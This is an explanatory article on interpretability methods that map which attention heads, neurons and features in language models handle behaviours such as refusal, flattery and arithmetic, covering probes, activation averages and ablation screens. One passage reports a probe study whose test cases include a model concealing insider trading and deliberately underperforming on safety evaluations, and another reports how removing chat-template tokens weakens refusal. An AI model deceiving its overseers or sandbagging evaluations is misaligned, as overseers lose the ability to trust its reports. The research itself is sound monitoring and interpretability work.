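# Behavioural census methods: mapping which parts of a language model handle which kinds of behaviour

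## What is a behavioural census of a language model?

A behavioural census of a language model scores every component of one kind (every attention head, say) on its part in each of a set of behaviours, such as refusing a request, flattering the user or adding numbers. Researchers run a fixed, labelled set of test prompts, called the prompt battery, through the model, measure every component on every prompt, and group the measurements by behaviour. The result is a table with a score for each component on each behaviour.

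People want such tables because a language model consists of millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody wrote down what any of them is for. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives safety, fairness and the repair of errors in critical settings as reasons for studying what happens inside. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) adds the hope of predicting how a model will behave on inputs unlike those it has already processed. That hope matters most to auditors, whose tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought of. An auditor who knew that refusal depends on a few heads could check those heads again after the developer retrains the model. For now this remains a hope, since most of the maps come from research groups working on fairly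 small models with public weights.

### The parts that a census can count

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long vector of numbers, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last one into a probability for every possible next token. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this to the stream $x$:

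$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{l,h}(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads. A head compares the current token with itself and all earlier tokens (together, $X$), gives each a weight, and writes a weighted mix of information from those positions into the current token's stream. The feed-forward block, FFN, then works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons matches the stream against a learned pattern and adds a learned vector, scaled by the strength of the match. Some models have several feed-forward blocks per layer, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

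Since every part adds to the same stream, the final score of a candidate next token is a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. This makes a census possible, because a researcher can inspect or delete a single term. But the terms are not independent. Later layers take an early head's output as part of their input, so most of that head's effect may reach the final score through other components.

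The number of rows depends on the kind of component. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 100 million parameters, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units if each coordinate of the residual stream after each layer is counted separately.

Heads and neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one of them does several unrelated jobs. Sparse autoencoders offer a different sort of row. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

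$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the activation, each $d_i$ is a learned direction (a feature), $f_i$ is how strongly that feature fires, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over. On any one input nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Kissane and colleagues found features for text about pets, for sentences that are questions, and for places where "board" should come next because it followed the same token earlier. Features tend to have clearer meanings than heads, but they don't reconstruct the activation exactly. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention output of a GPT-2 Small layer with its reconstruction, the model kept between 76 and 99 percent of the predictive performance it would have lost if they had deleted that output.

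### The table, and what a score can claim

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the format. Each figure represents how much worse the model performs a behaviour when a researcher switches off one attention head.

| Component | Refusing | Flattering | Adding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Layer 14, head 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 17, head 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
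| Layer 22, head 7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Head 5 of layer 3 matters for every behaviour tested, so it probably does a general job that all text requires. Head 2 of layer 14 is selective for refusing, which is the kind of result researchers hope to find.

The same table could hold different kinds of measurement. A high score from a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a label from a component's activation) would mean that information about the behaviour is *readable* at that head. A high score from comparing activations between two kinds of prompt would mean that the head is *active* during the behaviour. Only an intervention such as ablation (switching the component off) supports the claim that the behaviour *depends* on that component.

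In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. Quirke (2026) studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke trained classifiers on the output of small sets of heads. The classifiers distinguished kinds of task, such as date arithmetic and clock arithmetic, with accuracies of 0.77 to 0.91. Quirke adds that such results do not show that the model uses the information.

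Activity can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't show how much a model's accuracy depends on the active units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 points of English grammar. For each point, they picked the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. The selection was repeatable, with sets chosen from two separate halves of the sentences overlapping by 63 to 95 percent, averaged over the models. Switching the units off lowered accuracy on grammar by about 21 percentage points in Gemma-3-4B, but by less than one percentage point in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Switching off random units lowered it by 1.7 percentage points on average across the seven models. The points of grammar with the most consistent units were not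 the ones where switching those units off lowered accuracy most.

A census can also confuse the topic of a prompt, which is what the prompt is about, with the behaviour, which is what the model does in reply. If every prompt the model refuses in a battery asks about poisons and every prompt it answers asks about baking, a head that responds to the word "cyanide" will score high in the "refusing" column even if it plays no part in refusing. The prompt "Which houseplants are poisonous to cats?" reveals the mistake, because the topic is still poison but the model answers. A head that does contribute to refusal should also score on a request for help with tax fraud.

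### Probes in BERT and localisers from brain imaging

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) made an early map of this kind in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. It covered the layers of BERT, an earlier Google language model that encodes sentences and does not generate replies. The columns of their map were eight labelling tasks from linguistics, such as naming parts of speech and working out which phrases refer to the same person. For each task, they froze BERT and trained a classifier on a weighted mix of all its layers. The weights were learned during training, so large weights marked the layers most useful for the task. They also added layers one at a time and recorded how much each raised the score.

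In the 24-layer version, both measures placed the tasks in roughly the order of a linguistics textbook, with parts of speech lowest, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom. But for many tasks, most of the gain came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy examples that a classifier can guess from shallow cues. They also warned that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used", so the model may not need all the information that can be read from its layers.

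*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) examined individual attention heads rather than whole layers. One head did fairly well at linking phrases that refer to the same thing. Knowledge of grammar showed up best in combinations of heads. A classifier that combined the attention maps of many heads with ordinary word vectors recovered 77 percent of the grammatical links between words.

The second source of the method is neuroscience. To find the brain regions that process faces, researchers use a localiser, which compares brain activity while people look at faces with activity while they look at other objects, and picks out the places with the largest difference. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a language localiser to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, ran a statistical test on every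 unit, and kept the top 1 percent or less. They then switched these units off in ten of the models, which severely damaged the models' language. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units switched off, it finished the sentence correctly. Similar localisers for reasoning and social inference found specialised units in only three and four of the ten models, respectively.

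*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes this interpretation of the result. Some units in these models are outliers, and removing them harms a model whatever the task. A localiser may have selected those units. The comparison with random units does not rule this out, because a random 1 percent will miss most of the outliers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for something similar in their own study. They took only correct sentences, labelled half of them "incorrect" at random, and repeated the selection on two halves of the data. Outliers should have appeared in both sets, but the overlap was only 1 percent. This is evidence that the grammar units were not chosen for being outliers, but it does not answer the objection to the language network.

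### Reading all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small

The most patient work of this kind is an inspection by hand. Kissane and colleagues set out to describe every attention head in GPT-2 Small, and used sparse-autoencoder features as the evidence. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of the layer's twelve heads, laid end to end in one long vector. Every feature direction $d_i$ therefore falls into twelve slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature that head writes. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

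$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, the team kept the ten features with the largest share. One team member, Robert Krzyzanowski, then went through all the heads. For each feature, he could see the passages that activated it most strongly, the earlier tokens the information came from, and the next tokens the feature made more likely. When several of a head's ten features seemed related, he noted a possible role for that head.

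Some rows showed a clear pattern. The top six features of head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1) were all variants of the word "of". Nine of the ten features of head 0.5 identified it as a duplicate-token head, one that attends to earlier copies of the current token. In general, the first four layers dealt mostly with single words and word pairs, the middle layers with more abstract features such as phrases of reasoning and justification, and the last layer with grammatical adjustments. The method also found kinds of head already known from other research, including induction heads. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) defines these as heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

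All ten features belonged together in only 14 of the 144 heads. Eight more heads had one or two stray features, four did two clear jobs, and the remaining 118 did several. The team's estimate that about 90 percent of heads have more than one role counts the eight heads with strays as mixed. It also depends on how broadly the person reading the features defines a category. For example, the features of head 5.10 all track context, but he called the head mixed because the contexts were unrelated. One head, 10.2, was also checked independently. Its features suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in layer 10.

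The team call the procedure "a rough heuristic". Ten features is a small sample, the sorting relies on an imperfect proxy, and a head with one strong role and several weaker ones can appear to have only one. The method also misses work that several heads do jointly, because it favours features that depend mainly on one head. It therefore gives weak evidence when it suggests that a head has only one role, and better evidence when it suggests several.

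### What heads attend to and what they serve

A census can also record which tokens each head attends to, without measuring behaviour. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, a single-author preprint, took what he calls a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B as the model read passages from four novels. He first set aside the 60 percent of attention that falls on "sinks", tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker that receive a head's attention when no other token is useful. At each of 102,400 positions, he then divided the rest of every head's attention among twelve operations defined by the location of the attended token, such as attending to the previous token, a token 17 to 64 places back, an earlier copy of the current word, or the start of a sentence.

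About half of the remaining attention stayed within 64 tokens. Content words further back received 18 percent, and distant function words such as "the", which fitted none of the twelve operations, received 17 percent. Hardly any heads specialised. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for 23 percent of the attention, and Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. These counts depend on how the operations are defined. Counting distant function words as a separate operation moves 73 heads out of the diffuse class, and grouping the twelve operations into four families makes 191 heads nearly pure local readers.

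The novels have no behaviour labels, so this table doesn't link any head to refusing or to arithmetic. A head that attends to the previous token might contribute to either or both. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) instead scores heads on eight functions, such as retrieval, logic and mathematics, but the scores don't measure which tokens a head attends to. It covers six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and finds a small number of important heads for each function. Retrieval heads cluster in the middle layers, and mathematics heads appear more often in higher layers.

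Attention heads may be the wrong units for either census. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines a model in which one head puts most of its attention on the previous token and many others put a good deal there. Removing one small piece of the layer's weights, which spans multiple heads, destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it. A table with one row per head would spread that mechanism over many rows.

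Terminology is as unsettled as the choice of units. Researchers who start from brain imaging use the term "functional localisation", Ferrando and colleagues use "behaviour localisation", and Quirke uses "behavioural ablation screen". Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, survey dozens of "special attention heads" and sort them into four stages modelled on human thought, from recalling knowledge to preparing an expression. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that such catalogues are too crude to show how heads relate to one another, and that a single name is a poor fit for a head with several jobs. Papers also use the term "cognitive heads" in different ways. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, it means heads that matter for one of the paper's eight functions. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors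 of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) uses it for heads whose activations, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, let a classifier detect steps such as going back over earlier reasoning.

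## How does a battery of prompts become a map?

Before researchers can score anything in a census, they have to choose the behaviours, write and label the prompts, and pick the point in the text where they will take the measurement. Some of these choices determine what the finished map shows.

### Choosing categories and writing prompts

Many researchers borrow their categories from another field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) used Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that sorts questions into six levels of mental demand: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. They took questions already labelled with these levels from two educational datasets and discarded some so that each level had 188, for a total of 1,128. Equal numbers make a classifier's scores easier to interpret, because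 random guessing would be right one time in six.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, listed 53 traits in four domains: clinical conduct, general style and disposition, elementary teaching, and autonomous agent work. They took every trait from published research and included desirable and undesirable traits in each domain. Traits within a domain had to be conceptually distinct but could overlap. Overlap matters in a census because, if a model produces two traits in much the same way, no component can be selective for just one of them. "Premature reassurance" and "excessive validation", both on the clinical list, could be such a pair.

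Researchers can also group the model's activity first and name the groups afterwards. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) found groups that it describes as creative writing, competitive programming problems, and mathematics and physics. These are kinds of text, so they are closer to topics than to behaviours.

The next step is to write prompts, ideally in contrast pairs that differ only in the point under study. Zeng and colleagues wrote 40 questions for each trait and generated answers under two instructions, one calling for the trait and one for its absence, so both sets of answers cover the same subjects. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *The Assistant Axis*, using three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, wrote five instructions for each, and combined every instruction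 with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Because the questions are the same for every role, their subject matter cancels out when researchers compare averages. The instructions still differ, though. An instruction to play an oracle usually contains the word "oracle", so the model's activations may reflect that word as well as the role.

### What the prompt asks for and what the model did

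If a model answers a request for a poison recipe, the prompt could be labelled "harmful request" or "complied". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both labels to sort prompts for three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This test is easy to apply and repeatable, but it misses refusals in unusual words.

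Most behaviours have no stock phrase to search for, so researchers often ask a second language model to judge the responses. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to decide whether each response played its role fully, partly or not at all, and dropped those that did not play it at all. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, kept a pair of responses only if the judge gave the altruistic one at least 50 points out of 100 and the opposing one fewer than 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required the response to be coherent.

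Filtering makes the labels more accurate, but it leaves an uneven sample. Lu and colleagues kept any role with at least ten usable responses, so one role's average could be based on far fewer responses than another's. Sometimes no usable responses remain. When Zeng and colleagues instructed gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused to write any examples, so they could not measure that trait in the normal way.

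Behaviour on instruction can also differ from behaviour without it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set used instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another used simple role-playing scenarios. The test cases were more realistic, and included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in safety evaluations. Scores for separating honest from deceptive responses ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So for deception in this model, labels from staged examples carried over well to more realistic cases. This is encouraging because nearly all prompt batteries rely on staged examples, but other behaviours need to be tested separately.

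### Which token to read

A transformer produces an activation for every token at every layer, and a census normally uses one per prompt. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used the activation at the final token, because in these models it is the only position whose activation can depend on the whole prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found that even a shift of a few tokens can change the result. Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, which usually adds some marker tokens after the message. The team read the residual stream $h$ at the last token of the message and again at the last token of the template. At each position they computed two averages, $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ for refused harmful prompts and $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ for accepted harmless ones. They then measured which average the remaining prompts resembled more:

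$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{AH}})$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. At the end of the message, harmful prompts that the model accepted mostly resembled the harmful prompts it refused. At the end of the template, they resembled the harmless prompts it accepted, although in Llama-2 only in later layers. A census would therefore mostly map harmfulness if it used the message's last token, and refusal if it used the template's last token.

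The marker tokens also affect whether a model refuses harmful prompts. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, the refusal rate fell from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama-3-8B, from 98 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2-7B, and from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama-2-7B.

A trait such as sarcasm unfolds over a whole reply, so Lu et al. and Zeng et al. averaged the activations over all the tokens of the response. The average is steadier than the activation at a single token, but it mixes the causes of the behaviour with its effects, because once the model has written one sarcastic sentence, later activations partly reflect that sentence.

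After fixing the position, the researcher runs the battery and stores the activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so the battery of 1,128 questions yields about 148 million numbers. For a census of heads, the researcher also stores each head's output separately, before the layer adds it to the stream.

### Scoring with linear probes

A linear probe treats each component as a possible source of the label. The researcher trains one classifier per component and records how often it is right. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used a version with an exact solution, called ridge regression:

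$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y, \qquad \hat{Y} = X_{\text{test}}W$$

Each row of $X$ is the activation for one training example. $Y$ has one column per category, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 elsewhere. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the weights $W$ from growing too large. The probe predicts the category whose column in $\hat{Y}$ has the highest value. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used logistic regression, which learns similar weights but produces probabilities.

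The probe must face prompts that it did not train on. With 4,096 coordinates and only about a thousand prompts, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels at all, including random ones. Raimondi and Gabbrielli therefore divided their questions into six parts, trained on five, tested on the remaining one, and rotated until every question had served once as a test. This is cross-validation, and the accuracy at layer $l$ is

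$$A_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{l}^{(-i)}(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and the superscript $(-i)$ means that the probe did not train on question $i$.

Accuracy reached 90 percent at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, and at layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B. It was already well above chance in the earliest layers, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to the wording of the questions. Most of the probe's errors were between neighbouring levels, such as "remember" and "understand". But it also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbours, probably because both are often phrased as commands. Cross-validation cannot detect a probe's reliance on phrasing, because the same phrasing occurs in all six parts. Detecting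 it requires other controls, such as null probes (trained on an irrelevant distinction) and batteries that pair each topic with each behaviour.

High accuracy shows that a label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activation. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's dictionary form, for example "walk" for "walked". Linear probes did well in early layers but worse in later ones, with accuracy falling from about 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Small neural networks trained on the same activations lost less accuracy, so some of the information was still present in a form that a linear probe could not use.

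### Scoring with averages

A simpler method is to average the activations for each category and subtract. With $D^{+}$ for the examples that show the behaviour and $D^{-}$ for those that don't, Zeng and colleagues compute

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} h_l(x) - \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} h_l(x)$$

The length of $v_l$ is the distance between the two averages at layer $l$, and its direction shows which combination of coordinates separates them. Lu and colleagues obtained their "Assistant Axis" this way, by subtracting the average over all the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. They also found the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the normal behaviour. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71, so the axis is unlikely to be an accident of the subtraction.

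Distances between averages are less reliable as a map of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Raimondi and Gabbrielli found that the averages for neighbouring Bloom levels moved steadily apart with depth. But residual stream vectors usually grow longer as each layer adds to them, so raw distances can increase even when the categories are no easier to separate. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) points out that probes and distances can also disagree. One reason is that a model may encode a category in a small subspace, which a probe can find but which barely affects a distance computed over thousands of coordinates.

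For attention heads, the difference of averages has a convenient property. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so the difference $v_l$ is also a sum, and each component's share is

$$c_h = (\bar{o}_h^{+} - \bar{o}_h^{-}) \cdot \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{o}_h^{+}$ and $\bar{o}_h^{-}$ are the average outputs of head $h$ on the two sets of examples. The shares of the original token vector and of all heads and feed-forward blocks up to layer $l$ add up exactly to the length of $v_l$. A head with a negative share pushes the categories closer together. The score identifies the heads that *write* the difference into the stream, but it does not show whether a head computed the difference or copied it from another position, or whether any later layer uses it.

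Direct logit attribution measures what a head contributes to the model's choice of words. A logit is the score that a model gives a candidate next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. For head $h$ and token $t$, the contribution is

$$a_h(t) = \frac{o_h \cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

where $o_h$ is the head's output, $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $t$, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream before its final step. (Some models also subtract the mean first.) Researchers often compare two tokens. For refusal, they might compute $a_h(\text{Sorry}) - a_h(\text{Sure})$ and average it over the prompts in each category. A high value means that the head pushes the output towards "Sorry" directly.

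The method works only if some token can stand for the behaviour. Refusals often start in the same few ways, but flattery can start with almost any word. The score also leaves out heads that affect the output through later components, and may leave out useful heads that write something other than the answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) translated the outputs of individual heads into words by applying the model's final scoring step to them. On the prompt "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", several heads in layers 14 to 22 favoured words such as "company", "companies" and "firm", which describe the kind of answer required. Scoring heads only on the token "Nintendo" might miss these heads.

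All of these scores come from observing the model as it runs, so scoring every component takes little compute, but none of them replaces an ablation.

### Two rankings of the same three heads

Suppose a model refuses half the prompts in a battery and answers the other half. The researcher projects each head's output onto the direction that separates the two groups, which gives one number per head per prompt. The figures below are invented.

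| Head | Average when refusing | Average when answering | Standard deviation | Difference of averages | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 69% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 98% |
| C | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 84% |

The difference of averages puts the heads in the order A, C, B. The accuracy of a probe that sees only this one number puts them in the order B, C, A. (The accuracies assume that the numbers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both categories.)

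Head A contributes most to the gap between refusing and answering, but its output also varies widely between prompts for other reasons. On many prompts, its value would be normal for either category. Head B contributes little, but so consistently that a single cut-off at 1.0 classifies nearly every prompt correctly.

Head B matters more for building a monitor, and head A matters more for finding the source of the largest push along the refusal direction. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives 1 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, which is the same order the probe gave. Changing the scale therefore changes the ranking, even with the same model and prompts.

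### Putting the scores on one scale

Most censuses rescale their scores because different measures come in different units. The usual method is the z-score, which subtracts the average over all components from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used it to rank heads that help with ambiguous words in a model of 410 million parameters. The study converted five measures for each head to z-scores and averaged them. One measure was how much attention the head paid to nearby words that settle the meaning. Most heads scored low and a handful scored very high.

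A z-score measures how unusual a component is among its neighbours, so a component with a small effect can still have a high z-score. Some components will also look unusual by chance. In a table of 1,024 heads and 12 behaviours, normally distributed noise alone would produce about 17 z-scores above 3, so a census needs some correction for multiple testing.

Another option is to rescale each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) does this for its pictures of head scores but uses the original scores in its analysis. That choice is sensible because rescaling gives every map a brightest head, even when all the original scores are low.

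Researchers can also rescale the activations themselves, before they compute any score, and this turns out to matter a good deal.

### Sixteen task categories in four models

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, Bouwens (2026) ran a battery of 215 prompts through four instruction-tuned models, including Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The prompts covered 16 task categories, with about 13 in each. Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the residual stream, one for each layer examined.

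The four models shared a broad pattern in which some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. The models differed more in their late layers, where accuracy fell in Mistral-7B and the Llama model's confidence was more concentrated. To cross-check the category structure, Bouwens also examined sparse-autoencoder features, which are learned from activations without category labels.

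Bouwens reports that the data cannot support ranking the 16 categories by the layer at which each becomes readable and comparing the rankings between models. With 16 categories, the design has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rank correlation between two models only if the true correlation is about 0.65 or higher. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.) A true correlation of 0.5 would be interesting, but the design would miss it about half the time.

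The rankings also depend on how the activations were scaled. The standard procedure used z-scores. When Bouwens used the raw activations instead, the new ordering had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the original. When Bouwens divided each activation by its length, which keeps its direction and discards its size, the correlation was 0.101. With 16 items, chance alone often produces correlations of that size. So the same prompts and models gave nearly unrelated detailed orderings after a change that many papers would mention only briefly.

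Bouwens therefore describes layers only as early, middle or late, and does not claim exact rankings or a localised causal mechanism. Even this coarse result may reflect the prompts' topic, since prompts about spatial navigation probably share words such as "left" and "north", which a probe could detect in the first few layers.

### Labelling features with varied prompts

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025), a single-author preprint, starts with components that already seem to matter for one answer and uses a small battery of prompts to find out what they respond to. A census works in the other direction, from categories to components. The "probes" here are test prompts, not linear probes.

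The map starts from attribution graphs, each of which traces how a model arrived at one next token. A graph's nodes include learned features, and its links estimate how strongly each feature influences later features and the final answer. Birardi worked with Gemma-2-2B and a published dictionary of 2.5 million features. The graph for one short prompt can contain more than 600 features, and an experienced analyst needs about two hours to interpret it.

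The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the features with the most influence on the answer, up to a chosen share of the total.
2. Have a language model propose relevant concepts and write 5 to 10 prompts that preserve the sentence structure but change the content, for instance by replacing Texas with California. A person then checks the prompts.
3. Run the new prompts and record how each feature behaves: the token where it fires most strongly, how concentrated its activity is, and how closely the pattern matches the original one.
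4. Assign each feature to a group by fixed rules, and name the group.

The rules sort features by what they respond to. A feature whose strongest response falls on the same word in at least 80 percent of the prompts is a detector for that word. A feature whose response is spread across a phrase represents a relationship, such as "capital of". A feature in layer 7 or later that fires mostly on function words like "is" counts as a "Say X" feature, which promotes a particular next word.

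Birardi tested the method on five prompts. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the answer that passes through the retained features. The completeness score is the share of the influence arriving at each node that the graph accounts for.

| Prompt | Completeness, reduced graph | Completeness, full graph | Replacement, reduced graph | Replacement, full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
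| Opposite of "small" | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Capital of Texas | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Capital of California | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| The diaphragm muscle | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Average of the five | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The reduced graphs are much easier to read and still account for most of what reaches each node. But the scores that measure this do not test the labels, because they depend on which features Birardi kept. Birardi acknowledges that grouping the same 39 features in a completely different way left the scores almost unchanged.

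The evidence for the labels comes from one prompt, about Michael Jordan. Birardi compared the rule-based groups with groups formed by the similarity of the features' activations on the original prompt. Features in the same rule-based group peaked on the same token more often (0.425 against 0.183) and had more similar activity patterns (0.762 against 0.130). Part of that advantage is to be expected, because the rules use peak tokens to form the groups.

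A further test checked whether the 39 features retained for the Texas prompt behaved the same way on the California prompt, and 25 did. In this 26-layer model, those 25 were at layer 6.3 on average, while the 14 that didn't transfer averaged layer 16.4. Birardi concludes that early layers hold reusable structure and late layers specialise in particular outputs. One pair of prompts can't establish that in general, and a feature that promotes "Austin" was unlikely to transfer to a question whose answer is Sacramento.

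Birardi calls the validation correlational and leaves ablation for future work. Birardi set the thresholds by hand, using some of the examples later used for evaluation. The method failed on a French prompt when the test prompts were in English, and it remained unreliable after French ones were added. The correlation between how strongly a feature fires and how much influence it has in the graph was 0.02, which may be the paper's most useful result for anyone who builds a census from activity alone.

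## How do ablation screens find what a behaviour needs?

An ablation screen tests directly whether a behaviour depends on a component. The researcher runs the prompt battery on the intact model, switches off a component, runs the battery again, and records how much worse the model does in each category. If $P_b$ is performance on behaviour $b$, measured for example by accuracy or by the log-probability of the right answer, the damage from removing component $c$ is

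$$D_b(c) = P_b(\text{intact}) - P_b(\text{without } c)$$

An ablation screen switches off each component in turn and records the damage to each behaviour as a score in the census table. The scores depend on how the components are switched off, and testing every component alone is slow.

### What goes in the component's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so a researcher who removes a head must write something else in its place. To compare the options, it helps to split the head's output on a prompt $x$ into its average and its deviation from that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

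$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

- **Zero ablation** writes zeros, which removes both $\mu_h$ and $\delta_h(x)$.
- **Mean ablation** writes $\mu_h$, which removes only what was particular to this prompt.
- **Resampling ablation** writes the head's output on some other prompt $x'$. The value is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.

If a head writes almost the same vector on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant, zero ablation will do a lot of damage and mean ablation almost none. Mean ablation often suits a census better, because a constant carries no information about whether to refuse or answer. But the result depends on which prompts are averaged. If the model refuses all of them, the average contains the refusal signal, and mean ablation leaves it in place.

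*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a further option, optimal ablation, which writes whichever constant harms the model's predictions least.

In many models, replacing activations with their average instead of zero makes little difference. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their grammar experiment with averages, and in five models the damage from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or higher. The average activations in those models were already close to zero. In GPT-2, where they often are not, the correlation was 0.541. Using averages also weakened the main result, since ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by a mean of 7.88 percent, compared with 5.82 percent for random units.

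In one case in *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation could hardly distinguish two groups of heads, because removing either group lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which tested factual recall in GPT-2 Small, the first feed-forward block had the largest effect under both zero and mean ablation, but effect sizes differed between the two methods.

The choice of replacement matters most when researchers reverse the test, keeping only the components they found and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three replacements gave results within seven percentage points of each other when used to remove the components that mattered for a prediction. In the reversed test, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampling. Zeros did better because they also deleted the parts of the model that push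 against the right answer, a reason unrelated to the components under test.

### Subtracting the largest side effect

A head that matters for everything will show high damage in every column. To find the heads that matter for one behaviour in particular, Quirke ranked them by selectivity, which is the damage to the target category minus the largest damage to any other category:

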